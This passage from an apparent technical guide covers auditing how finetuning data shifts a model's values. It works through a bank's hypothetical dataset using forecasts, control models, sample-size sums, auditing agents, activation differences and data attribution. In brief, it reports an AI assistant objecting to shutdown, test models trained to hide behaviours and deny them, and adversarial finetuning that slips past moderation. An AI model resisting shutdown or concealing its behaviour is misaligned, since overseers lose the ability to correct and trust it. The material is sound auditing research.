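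In another test, Wang and colleagues forecast how often the model would give unsafe answers after finetuning on harmless instructions. Finetuning raised the rate from 40.75% to 41.85% when the instructions included some safety topics, and to 44.85% when they included none. The forecasts, 47.25% and 52.10%, were too high but in the right order. For the data with safety topics, subtracting the average activation raised the rate to 48%, about as much as adding it did, so at least part of that forecast may come from disturbing the model rather than from the data.

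The favourites datasets were also easier to forecast than the bank's file, because every example carried the hidden preference. Four examples were enough to forecast a rise for Reagan. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of ordinary and slanted examples would be harder, and they didn't test one. In the bank's data, 3,000 routine answers would dominate the average. The bank could average only the 1,000 answers about financial trouble, but it would then be forecasting the effect of a different dataset.

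### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they require from the auditor.

| Method | Access to the original model | Main cost | What the auditor must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading by a person or language model | None | Reading time or a few model calls | Nothing, though a list of possible effects helps |
| Forecaster trained on earlier runs | Answers to test questions | Dozens of earlier finetuning runs | A list of behaviours and results for each |
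| Few-shot preview | Answers to test questions | A few thousand long prompts | Test questions and representative examples |
| Persona vectors | Activations | The model's own answer to every training prompt | A description of each trait |
| Ranking of values | Activations, or none with text embeddings | Example answers for every value | A long list of comparable values |
| Manipulating Data Features | Activations, and the ability to change them | 10–27% of the GPU time of finetuning | Test questions and a value for $\alpha$ |

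Forecasts based on sparse autoencoders also need activations. Goodfire reports that such forecasts closely matched what preference training changed, but they predict features of the text more readily than a stance on a specific question.

Only open-ended reading can suggest an effect that nobody has thought of. The other methods test for traits or topics the auditor has already chosen, so they miss shifts outside that set. The bank could start by asking several language models what its data might teach, without giving them a list of possible effects, and use their guesses to choose topics for the other methods. A wrong guess adds only a few test questions.

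If the bank plans to finetune a closed model such as Gemini, it can't use methods that need that model's activations. It could run those methods on an open-weight model instead, since many side effects appear in more than one model. But this would be least reliable for subliminal learning, which often depends on the teacher and student being the same model. If the bank plans to finetune an open-weight model such as Llama 3.3 70B, it can use every method in the table except the trained forecaster, which doesn't yet exist for values.

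None of these methods is accurate enough to approve a dataset. There is good evidence that the few-shot preview predicts the direction of a shift in values, at least for one-sided data, but no method reliably predicts its size. Forecasting also saves little time on a small dataset. Wang and colleagues needed about 42 minutes on one GPU to finetune Qwen3-14B on the panda data and about 7 minutes to make the forecast. A bank that can spare 42 minutes can train the model and test it instead.

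Forecasts are more useful for deciding what to test. If the few-shot preview makes answers about welfare sterner, the bank should test the trained model with many welfare questions. If the preview shows no change on criminal sentencing, the bank should still include some sentencing questions, because the preview tends to miss shifts of that kind. The bank should also write down its forecasts before any training, so that it can't later convince itself that it expected the result.

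## Comparing the model before and after a trial run

A trial run lets the bank measure the effect of its data, which gives more direct evidence than any forecast. The bank finetunes the model as it would for production, puts the same questions to the original and the adapted model, and compares the answers. This comparison is called a behavioural diff. Finetuning on almost anything changes a model's answers a little, so a control model is used to show how much change to expect from finetuning in general. The comparison also covers only the subjects the bank asks about, but an open-ended search can find changes elsewhere.

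### Using the production recipe

The trial run should match the production run in the version of the original model, the examples and their proportions, and the training method and settings. Settings that use less compute can make a shift harder to detect. When Graham and colleagues finetuned Gemma-3 on right-leaning economics answers, the model moved 0.039 to the right on their 0-to-1 scale. With half the LoRA rank it moved only 0.020, and with half as many passes through the data it moved 0.035.

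Leaving out the ordinary examples can exaggerate a shift by an unpredictable amount. When Graham and colleagues mixed 200 economics answers with 200 generic ones on subjects like programming and productivity, GPT-4.1's leftward shift fell by half, from 0.20 to 0.10, but its rightward shift fell from 0.20 to 0.02. They suggest that the rightward shift fell more because the right-leaning data was working against the model's existing lean. So if the bank finetunes only on its 1,000 answers about financial trouble, it can't simply divide the resulting shift by four to account for the other 3,000 pairs.

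The bank should also repeat the run with several random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. One run can be unrepresentative. About a third of the datasets that Ye and colleagues retested failed to reproduce their intended effect. Three runs are a reasonable minimum. If a finetuning service doesn't let customers set the seed, the bank can submit the same job three times.

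Repeating runs is practical for a model of moderate size. Graham and colleagues finetuned Gemma-3 12B 16 times in about 1.3 hours on one GPU, although their datasets had at most 200 examples. The bank's runs would take longer, but probably hours rather than weeks.

### Subtracting the effect of finetuning in general

For the control, the bank finetunes the original model on neutral data with the same recipe, the same number of examples and answers of similar length. Let $\bar{s}(p, m)$ be the average score of model $m$'s answers to prompt $p$. The shift on that prompt is

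$$\Delta_{\text{adapted}}(p) = \bar{s}(p, \text{adapted}) - \bar{s}(p, \text{original})$$

and the shift after allowing for the control is

$$D(p) = \Delta_{\text{adapted}}(p) - \Delta_{\text{control}}(p)$$

Suppose each answer to a question in the bank gets a score from 0 (the individual is entirely responsible) to 1 (the institution is). On a question about a tenant who is behind with the rent, the original model averages 0.55, the adapted model 0.45 and the control 0.52. The adapted model shifted by −0.10 and the control by −0.03, so $D$ is −0.07.

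The original model's score appears in both shifts and cancels out, so $D$ is the adapted model's score minus the control's. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of neutral data. Balanced answers on the same subject can fail badly as neutral data, even though they may seem the obvious choice. On Gemma-3, the balanced economics data moved the model 0.060 to the right, further than the right-leaning data did. Subtracting that shift would turn the right-leaning data's shift of −0.039 into +0.021, and the auditor would report a slight move to the left.

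The bank could instead keep its 3,000 routine pairs and replace the 1,000 answers about financial trouble with 1,000 more routine pairs in the same house style. $D$ would then estimate the effect of the answers about financial trouble. It would miss any slant in the routine pairs and any values carried by the house style, because both models train on these. The bank should therefore report the raw shift from the original model next to $D$. If the raw shift is large and $D$ is small, the cause may be the bank's style, its routine content, or finetuning in general. A second control, trained on unrelated text in another style, could help distinguish these causes.

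The bank should judge each shift by the standard it has chosen for that subject, such as its written policy on missed payments or the original model's views on criminal sentencing.

### Four kinds of question

Graham and colleagues tested their economics models on new economics questions, on ten groups of value questions about other subjects, on eight groups of everyday questions, and on questions where they expected no change. The bank needs the same range:

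- **In-domain questions** concern late fees, overdrafts and loans. They must not appear in the training data, or the test will partly measure memory.
- **Distant value questions** cover subjects such as welfare, sentencing, schools and the environment. The bank should add some that lie closer to its data, such as a loan between relatives.
- **Everyday questions** ask for things like a holiday plan or a gift idea, where a value might appear in what the model recommends.
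- **Questions where no shift is expected** are about matters like descaling a kettle.

Everyday questions can reveal a lot about how the model changed. Right-leaning economics data moved answers about work and education by −0.20, about as much as it moved answers in many of the openly political categories.

The last group of questions, where no shift is expected, checks the measurement itself. A large shift there suggests that the judge is responding to style. The left-leaning economics data moved these answers by +0.05, against an average of about +0.20 on the ten value subjects, so most of the measured shift probably concerns values. The food-safety data gave a much worse result. After finetuning on its accurate answers, written in a plain scientific voice, the model scored 0.27 lower for credulity on these questions, a bigger change than in any other category. An auditor who looked only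 at parenting (−0.21) or fashion (−0.17) would have reported a change in outlook. The pattern arises partly because the original model's answers on health and science already scored close to 0 and couldn't fall much further.

The bank should write all its questions before it sees any answers, and use the same system prompt with every model. Some of the questions should include the greetings or templates that mark particular sources, in case these act as triggers.

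### Varying the slant of the question

How someone words a question also affects whether a slant appears. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an evaluation of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, and emotionally charged in each direction. GPT-5 thinking grades the answers for five faults:

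1. Dismissing the user's viewpoint.
2. Amplifying the user's political stance.
3. Presenting political opinions as the model's own.
4. Covering one side where several are legitimate.
5. Refusing a political question without good reason.

OpenAI's models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts. Charged prompts produced moderate bias, and charged liberal prompts had the largest effect. A bank that asked its model only polite, neutral questions could miss such a shift. The bank could also write a charged version of its overdraft question from each side, such as "Why do banks rob people who are already broke?" and "Why should careful customers pay for people who can't budget?"

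OpenAI evaluated its own products against its own published principles and reports that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% better than their predecessors. The bank can use the method without accepting that result. It should run the evaluation on the original, adapted and control models and compare the scores. It shouldn't expect any of them to score zero, because even OpenAI's reference answers didn't.

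The evaluation's score measures how much bias an answer contains, whichever side the bias favours, so a model that moved from a slight left lean to an equal right lean could get the same total score. The bank would need a separate score for direction to detect that change.

### Why questionnaires can fail to predict open answers

An auditor can measure a shift in three main ways. An LLM judge can score the model's open answers, the model can choose between two prepared answers, or it can fill in an opinion survey. Forced choices and surveys are cheap to run and don't need a judge, and surveys also let the auditor compare the model with real groups of people. Open answers are closest to what customers will read.

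The three methods sometimes disagree. The table shows how much Gemma-3 changed, as measured by two of them, after finetuning on four of Graham and colleagues' datasets.

| Training data | Judge's score for open answers | Share of left-coded choices |
|---|---|---|
| Answers recommending country music | 0.04 right | 0.26 right |
| Answers praising classical music | no clear shift | 0.12 right |
| Pseudoscientific food-safety answers | no clear shift | 0.12 right |
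| Workplace answers centred on the employee | 0.05 left | 0.07 left |

The two scales differ, so the sizes of the shifts aren't directly comparable. But an auditor who used only forced choices would report that the classical-music and food data had shifted the model to the right, even though its open answers had not detectably shifted.

The order of the options explains some disagreements of this kind. When Graham and colleagues reversed the options, the original GPT-4.1 changed its usual choice on 18% of the questions. It did so on 40% after finetuning on right-leaning economics and on 4% after finetuning on left-leaning economics. Finetuning had therefore changed the model's preference for the first option as well as its politics. The balanced data seemed to have almost no effect (−0.01) when the right-coded option always came first, but the effect was −0.10 when averaged over both orders.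 Graham and colleagues don't report the two orders separately for Gemma-3, so part of the gap in the table may be a stronger preference for the first option.

Models can also avoid a subject when asked open questions. Korver and colleagues asked models directly for their views, for example of the Republican Party, and many replied that they had no opinion. The same models leaned, usually slightly to the left, on the Political Compass, where they had to agree or disagree. A survey can thus reveal a tendency that users would rarely see, or would see only if they pressed the model for an answer.

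In the same study, the Political Compass and the judged open answers correlated at 0.95 or more, but the comparison included models that Korver and colleagues had deliberately pushed far to the left and right. Two tests that can both tell these models apart will correlate strongly even if neither can measure a shift of 0.05, so the correlation does not show that either test would do.

Surveys also ask for a model's opinion of a policy instead of the practical help that customers ask for. A bank's assistant could give a moderate answer about welfare in a survey and still never mention refunds when customers ask about overdraft charges. OpenAI similarly criticises multiple-choice tests for covering little of everyday use.

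Surveys are still a useful check, particularly outside the United States. Graham and colleagues gave their models the 2021 edition of the Wahl-O-Mat, a German government tool that matches voters to parties by their views on 38 policy statements. The original GPT-4.1 agreed most with the Greens, at 86%. After finetuning on right-leaning economics in an academic tone, it still agreed most with the Greens, at 75%. After finetuning on the same arguments in a friendly assistant's tone, it agreed most with the free-market FDP, at 77%. After finetuning on the country-music data, it agreed most with the AfD, the party furthest to the right, at 89%.

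The main measure for the bank should be judged open answers, with forced choices, showing the options in both orders, as a check on the judge. The same judge should score all the models' answers in random order, with the model names hidden. Any political lean in the judge will then largely cancel out of the comparison, unless the house style changes the judge's errors. To check for this, people should label a sample of answers from each model.

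### How many prompts the test needs

The number of prompts depends on the smallest shift that matters to the bank, $\delta$, and on how much the difference between two models varies from prompt to prompt, which the standard deviation $\sigma$ measures. The usual formula is

$$n = \left(\frac{(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta})\,\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

where $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of size $\delta$. If $\sigma$ is 0.25 and the bank wants to detect a shift of 0.05, it needs $(2.80 \times 0.25 / 0.05)^2$, or about 196 prompts.

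This covers one overall test. If the bank tests ten categories separately and uses the Bonferroni correction, each test has to meet a 0.5% level. That raises $z_\alpha$ to 2.81 and the requirement to about 333 prompts per category.

| Smallest shift to detect | Prompts for one overall test | Prompts per category, ten categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 545 | 924 |
| 0.05 | 196 | 333 |
| 0.10 | 49 | 83 |

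A standard deviation of 0.25 is fairly cautious, because the confidence intervals that Graham and colleagues report for Gemma-3 imply values from about 0.07 to 0.25, depending on the dataset. The value for the right-leaning economics data is about 0.18, and with that value 100 prompts would be enough to detect a shift of 0.05. The bank can estimate its own standard deviation from a pilot of 50 prompts.

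A category with few questions can reveal only large shifts. Most categories in the food-safety experiments had between 10 and 25 questions. With a standard deviation of 0.25, a test with 10 questions would reliably detect only shifts of about 0.22 or more, and a test with 25 questions only shifts of about 0.14 or more. A finding of "no significant change" in such a category therefore doesn't rule out smaller shifts.

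Claiming that a category has not shifted by more than 0.05 requires a confidence interval entirely between −0.05 and +0.05. With 196 prompts, the interval extends 0.035 on each side of the estimate, so the estimate has to fall within 0.015 of zero. Even if the data had no effect, this would happen only about 60% of the time. About 263 prompts would raise the chance to 80%.

Running each prompt several times reduces the randomness in the answers, but for the same total number of answers, more prompts give a more precise average. The prompts should also be reasonably independent. OpenAI's 500 prompts cover only 100 topics, and a model's answers to five versions of one question will tend to be similar. If the correlation between those answers were 0.5, the 500 prompts would give about as much information as 167 unrelated ones.

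No number of prompts can remove the variation between training runs. Suppose the average shift varies from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 0.02. The variance of the estimated $D$ is then roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{2\,\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{k}$$

where $k$ is the number of runs of each kind, adapted and control. With 196 prompts and one run of each, the 95% margin of error grows from 0.035 to about 0.066, which is wider than the shift the bank is looking for. Three runs of each reduce it to about 0.047. If the bank finds that its runs differ this much, it should pay for more runs before it writes more prompts.

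### Letting an agent search for changes

To find changes that a fixed set of prompts misses, the bank can have a language model question both the original and adapted models, choosing each question based on earlier answers.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, tested this on models from OpenAI's finetuning service. Eight were finetuned on datasets that could make a model harmful while passing content moderation, and five on benign datasets. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, could read the training data, question the original and finetuned models, and run a safety test. It then gave the finetuned model a risk score from 0 to 10.

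Across more than 1,400 audits, the best result was a detection rate of 56.2% with false alarms in 1% of the audits of benign models. This detection rate is fragile because each set of tools had only 100 benign audits, so 1% is a single false alarm. With the same tools and no false alarms allowed, it fell to 6.2%.

The results for different tools are more useful to the bank. At the 1% false-alarm rate:

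| What the agent could do | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Question the two models | 1.4% |
| Read individual training examples | 23.1% |
| Both | 20.3% |
| Both, plus a summary of the whole dataset | 43.7% |
| Both, plus a safety test that the agent could tailor to the data | 47.7% |

An agent that only compares the models has little idea where to look. Reading the data gives it ideas to test, but an agent that reads only a few examples can easily miss a small group of examples elsewhere in the file, so a summary of the whole file helps. The bank's agent should therefore start with the stance counts and suggested patterns from earlier stages of the audit.

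Combining several audits also helped. Egler and colleagues ran ten separate audits of a model and gave the reports to another agent, which could investigate further before deciding. With access only to the data and the two models, this approach detected 49.4% of the harmful models with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent.

Unintended damage caused the most trouble. The agent often gave benign models high risk scores, sometimes with good reason. One model, finetuned on a language with little training data, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests. Egler and colleagues had to count such cases as false alarms because nobody had meant any harm. A bank's dataset is also likely to have unintended side effects, so a label of "harmful" or "benign" would be of little use. The bank should ask its agent for a list of differences between the models, with the prompts and answers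 that demonstrate each one.

The bank's agent would also need different instructions, since Egler and colleagues asked theirs to look for safety failures. It may not detect a slant in advice about debt as well as theirs detected safety failures.

### Which tools help an agent

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on a larger collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of the behaviours are close to value shifts, such as scepticism about AI regulation or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to their behaviour. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

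With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best tools used a second language model to write many varied inputs for the target model and returned all the results. With these tools, the agent succeeded in 58.0% of attempts when the target continued plain text, 53.2% when it wrote what a user might say next, and 51.6% when it completed answers whose opening words were already in place. When the agent had to write the inputs for these three methods itself, it did no better than with conversation alone.

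Sheshadri and colleagues call this problem the tool-to-agent gap, where a tool can produce good evidence that an agent fails to use. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without the second model, the agent never tried it. Some tools also distracted the agent. When it had summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool, it spent time on the suspicions they raised and missed behaviours it would otherwise have found. Its success rate fell to 30.9%.

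Tools that read or alter the target's activations did worse than the best conversational ones, though they sometimes made a large difference. In one group of models, the agent detected the scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by conversation alone, because the models showed it only when discussing specific legislation. It succeeded in 8 attempts with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to features related to AI governance, and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. A bank's assistant might likewise show a slant only when a customer mentions a particular product or rule.

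The training method mattered more than most of the tools. Models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it were the easiest to investigate. The hardest group had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. No tool improved the success rate on that group by more than 2.1 percentage points.

The bank's task is easier in some ways. It has the training data and the original model, its own model was not trained to conceal anything, and a newer agent would probably do better than Claude Haiku 4.5. But the researchers deliberately implanted each behaviour and checked that it appeared, whereas an accidental shift may be weaker and spread over many subjects.

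The bank should treat the agent's findings as hypotheses, just like patterns discovered in the data. It can test each finding by running new prompts on the adapted and control models from every seed.

### Testing whether the answers differ at all

Another approach is to test whether two sets of answers differ without saying in advance how. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a test by Levin and colleagues for this purpose. It works as follows:

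1. Put the same questions to both versions of the model several times.
2. Convert every answer into an embedding.
3. Average the embeddings for each version and calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages.
4. For each question, pool the answers from both versions, divide them again at random, and recalculate the similarity. Repeat this many times.

The p-value is the share of random divisions that give a similarity as low as the real one or lower:

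$$p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[s_t \le s_{\text{observed}}\right]$$

If the two versions behave alike, it shouldn't matter which version gave which answer, and the real similarity will look like the similarities computed after randomly shuffling the answers between versions. Shuffling separately for each question prevents differences between questions from affecting the result.

The researchers gave models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 either a neutral system prompt or one with a religious or political slant. Some of the slanted prompts included an instruction not to mention the model's beliefs. With general questions about religion or politics, the test classified 95% to 100% of the pairs correctly. It could detect belief in a particular conspiracy theory even when none of the questions mentioned it.

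However, Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to system prompts, and they warn that the method can flag differences that don't matter. In earlier work by Levin and colleagues, spelling mistakes in a system prompt were enough to cause such a difference. Finetuning is meant to change how a model writes, so the bank's adapted model would almost certainly differ significantly from the original on every topic, and the bank would learn nothing about the model's values.

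It makes more sense to use the test to compare the adapted model with a control that writes in the same house style. The bank could run it topic by topic and read the answers on the topics where the two models differ most. If they differ on sentencing, a topic on which neither model had training data, someone should find out why. The test can't show which way the answers moved, so it only helps the bank decide where to use the judge and human readers.

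### Reading the difference in activations

If the weights are available, the bank can also compare the models' activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 pieces of text, chosen without regard to the finetuning data, through a model before and after finetuning. For each of the first five tokens they calculated the average difference at a middle layer:

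$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{average over texts of } \left(h^{\text{adapted}}_j - h^{\text{original}}_j\right)$$

where $h_j$ is the activation at token $j$. They interpreted the result in two ways. One converts $\bar{\delta}_j$ into the words that it most resembles. The other adds a multiple of it to the adapted model's activations while the model answers ordinary requests, which makes the effects of finetuning much more obvious. After finetuning on risky financial advice, for example, a model that received a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist wrote about high-growth stocks instead.

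A GPT-5 agent then tried to work out the purpose of the finetuning without seeing the training data. With the activation results and five questions to the models, it identified the general purpose for 91% of the 33 test models. The best agent without the activation results identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

The bank already knows what its data is about, so it gains nothing from identifying the topic. A more relevant test used a model that had picked up a preference for cats from number sequences alone, an effect called subliminal learning. The agent identified this preference from the activation results without asking the models any questions. A method that can find a preference that isn't visible in the data would be useful for checking the bank's 1,200 model-written answers.

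The bank's data is a harder case than most of these because only a quarter of its examples concern financial trouble, and those examples don't all take the same stance. Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting, where a model learns to represent a theme constantly because every training example shares it. When they mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agent could no longer reliably identify the purpose of the finetuning. Broad training for conversation left little or no trace, and realistic finetuning for a particular field left a weaker trace than the test models had.

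In a later study, *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) question whether results from such test models apply to other models. They trained small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The models still differed widely in how easy they were to read, which suggests that readability depends on more than how strongly a model shows its quirk. No ranking of the training methods by readability held for every quirk and both of the original models.

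The difference was especially large for student models, which had learned a quirk from another model's answers. A tool that describes activations in words identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in their students. For students whose teacher had learned its quirk from preference data, the figure was 5.6%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that a teacher expresses the quirk in its normal style, so the student's training data lacks the odd wording that can make a quirk easy to identify.

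Szablewski and colleagues also found that mixing in unrelated data didn't reliably hide a quirk. In eight comparisons with the same tool, readability fell in two, rose in two and hardly changed in four. This conflicts with the earlier result, perhaps because they kept the strength of the behaviour constant, while in the earlier experiments the model sometimes also learned less of what the data was meant to teach. Their models had only about a billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to the model a bank would use.

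Comparing the adapted model's activations with the original model's generally worked better than reading the adapted model alone, and the bank can make this comparison with any open-weight model. If the difference points to blame or thrift, the bank should write questions about that theme and test the model with them. Finding nothing readable is weak evidence of safety, especially for the 1,200 answers from a stronger model, because the models trained on another model's answers were the hardest to read.

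## Tracing a value shift to the examples behind it

If the trial runs show that the bank's adapted model has become harder on people in debt, the bank will want to know which examples to remove or rewrite. The stance counts provide some candidates, but the answers that take a stance most openly aren't necessarily the ones that caused the change. Data attribution estimates how much each training example, or group of examples, contributed to a behaviour.

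### The effect of one training step

Attribution needs the behaviour as a single number, $S(\theta)$, that depends on the model's weights $\theta$. For the bank, this could be how much likelier the model finds a stance A answer than a stance B answer, averaged over $m$ test questions:

$$S(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[\log p_\theta(a_j \mid q_j) - \log p_\theta(b_j \mid q_j)\big]$$

Here $q_j$ is a question, and $a_j$ and $b_j$ are prepared answers that take stance A and stance B.

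*Concept Influence* (2026) requires this number to be differentiable, meaning it must change smoothly as the weights change. A judge's score for a finished answer isn't differentiable, but Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) found a way to use such scores in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They sampled ten answers to each question, had a judge score them, and weighted each answer by how far its score was from the average for that question.

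The next ingredient is the gradient, a list with one entry per weight that shows how fast a quantity rises as that weight increases. Training on an example $z$ moves the weights a small step against the gradient of the example's loss $\ell$, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla \ell(z, \theta)$$

For a small step, $S$ changes by roughly its own gradient times the movement of the weights. Substituting the step gives

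$$\Delta S \approx -\eta\; \nabla S(\theta) \cdot \nabla \ell(z, \theta)$$

The dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. If $\Delta S$ is positive, training on the example pushes the model towards stance A.

Suppose a toy model has two weights, a learning rate of 0.1 and a score gradient of $(2, -1)$. An example with loss gradient $(-1, 0.5)$ changes the score by $-0.1 \times (-2 - 0.5) = 0.25$. A hundred other examples each have loss gradient $(-0.05, 0)$, so each adds 0.01 and together they add 1.0. The top-ranked example has 25 times the influence of any other but accounts for only a fifth of the total, so deleting it would leave most of the shift in place.

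### What influence functions add

The one-step estimate ignores what happens afterwards. Once an example has moved the weights, the other examples may pull them back. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, instead estimate where the weights would end up after training if one example counted slightly more:

$$I(z) = -\nabla S(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z, \theta^*)$$

where $\theta^*$ is the trained weights and $H$ is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. In a steep direction, any movement makes the model worse on the other examples, so the inverse $H^{-1}$ shrinks the estimated effect. In a flat direction, the weights can move a long way at little cost.

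If the toy model's loss has a curvature of 4 along the first weight and 0.5 along the second, the large example scores 1.5 and the hundred small ones score a combined 2.5. The large example's share rises from 20% to 37.5% because part of its effect comes through the second weight, where the loss is flatter.

The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, so a model with 7 billion parameters has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation called EK-FAC, which handles each layer's part of the Hessian separately and represents it with much smaller matrices. This made it possible to study models with up to 52 billion parameters, when the previous record was 300 million.

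One test traced an AI assistant's objection to being shut down to the training texts that most influenced it. In a model with 810 million parameters, those texts shared little with the objection except words such as "continue" and "existing". In the largest model, the most influential texts shared its theme, and the top one was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with a crew to stay. A keyword search would miss that kind of link. Influence was usually spread over many texts rather than a handful.

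Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions are often a poor match for the results of actually retraining a neural network, because these functions describe only small changes around the trained weights.

Several newer methods compress the gradients or approximate the curvature differently. TracIn avoids the Hessian and adds up one-step estimates from several points during training. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) provides free software for many of these methods, so a bank wouldn't have to write its own.

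Most of these methods do worse when many documents teach the same thing. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) finetuned a small Qwen model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught each one. When one document taught each fact, the TRAK method ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, fewer than 10% of the right documents made the top 50. Another method, EK-FAC, fell from 70% to 45%. A slant in the bank's data would repeat the same lesson in hundreds of answers, so it would resemble the harder case. Plain word matching did well throughout, but only because each invented fact came with distinctive words.

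### Scoring groups

The influence behind a slant is probably spread thinly across many examples, so the bank should add up the scores by supplier, topic or template. The table uses invented scores to show how the totals might look for the bank's 1,000 answers about financial trouble. A positive total means that those examples push the model towards stance A.

| Source | Answers | Highest single score | Total for the source |
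|---|---|---|---|
| Old chat logs | 400 | 0.0006 | +0.060 |
| Help pages | 100 | 0.0004 | +0.005 |
| Contractors | 200 | 0.0020 | −0.020 |
| Stronger model | 300 | 0.0005 | +0.045 |

The top-ranked answer came from a contractor, but the contractors' answers as a whole reduce the shift. If the bank dropped their batch because of that answer, it should expect the shift to grow from 0.090 to 0.110. A source can also have a large total just because it contains many answers, so the bank should compare each total with those of random groups of the same size.

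Adding up scores assumes that examples act independently. Two near-duplicates can each score highly, even though training on both has about the same effect as training on one. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for this. For a group $G$ in a dataset of $N$ examples,

$$\text{effect of removing } G \approx \frac{1}{N}\nabla S^{\top} u_G + \frac{1}{2N^2}\, u_G^{\top} H_S\, u_G$$

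where $u_G$ is the sum of $H^{-1}\nabla\ell$ over the group and $H_S$ is the curvature of the score itself. The left-hand term is the ordinary sum, and the right-hand term measures how far the members of the group overlap or work against each other. In six tests, this matched the results of retraining much better than the ordinary sum did. But those tests used small classifiers, so nobody knows how much the correction would help with a language model's values.

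### How OpenAI traced its goblins

Group comparisons can work without gradients. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company investigated its models' growing use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

OpenAI found the first clue by sorting responses by the personality setting users had chosen. The "Nerdy" setting produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained creature words with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward for sounding nerdy favoured the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets.

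The reward applied only to training with the Nerdy prompt, but the habit grew at almost the same relative rate without that prompt. OpenAI attributes this to a feedback loop in which the reward made the model mention goblins more often, some of its outputs became finetuning data, and finetuning strengthened the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's finetuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins.

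An attribution method that ranked only those examples would have missed the reward that started the loop. A bank that uses reinforcement finetuning should therefore consider its graders as possible causes too. OpenAI found the cause only after GPT-5.5 had started training. It removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its data, but it doesn't report a controlled retraining run that would confirm the explanation.

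### Ranking examples by activations

Using activations to rank examples takes less compute. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Xiao and Aranguri (2026), investigated an unintended behavior in the open model OLMo 2 7B. After preference training, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, but only when the prompt also included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

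The method works as follows:

1. Collect prompts on which the model behaves differently before and after preference training. The researchers used 150.
2. Run both responses through the earlier model and subtract the activations of the old response from those of the new one. The average of these differences is the probe, a direction that represents the change in behaviour.
3. For every preference pair, subtract the activations of the rejected response from those of the chosen one.
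4. Rank the pairs by how closely their direction matches the probe, using cosine similarity.

In the top-ranked pairs, the chosen response typically complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. The researchers removed the top 30,000 of about 378,000 pairs and repeated the preference training. Harmful responses fell by 63%, more than when they used a gradient-based ranking or an LLM judge to choose the pairs. Swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on those 30,000 pairs instead reduced harmful responses by 78%, but slightly lowered maths performance.

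The probe cost about $30 to run on the whole dataset, compared with $320 for the gradients and $500 for the judge. However, the other two rankings did better when the researchers removed only a small number of pairs.

They also tried group attribution. Twenty language models had written the responses, and dropping every pair that involved the four worst models cut harmful responses by 84%. The 84% can't be compared fairly with the 63%, because group attribution probably removed far more data. If all 20 models had contributed equally, it would have removed about 37% of the pairs, compared with 8% in the earlier test. Each ranking method also ranked a different set of four models as the worst, so a company shouldn't drop a supplier because of one ranking.

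### Influence within a single example

Sometimes a few words account for most of an example's effect. In one of the bank's answers, they might be "you should have" in the middle of a paragraph about fees. In experiments with invented facts, Yu and colleagues found that standard methods obscure such words by averaging over the whole document. The usual loss also gives little weight to words that the trained model already predicts well. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to a token, the token's gradient includes a factor of $1 - p$, which is only 0.01 at 99% confidence. When Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

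Influential tokens can also look meaningless. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, finetuned Llama-3.2-1B on lists of random numbers that no model had written. They estimated how much each number pushed the model towards naming the elephant as its favourite animal. Then they trained new models on the same lists but left some numbers out of the loss, so the models weren't trained to predict those numbers.

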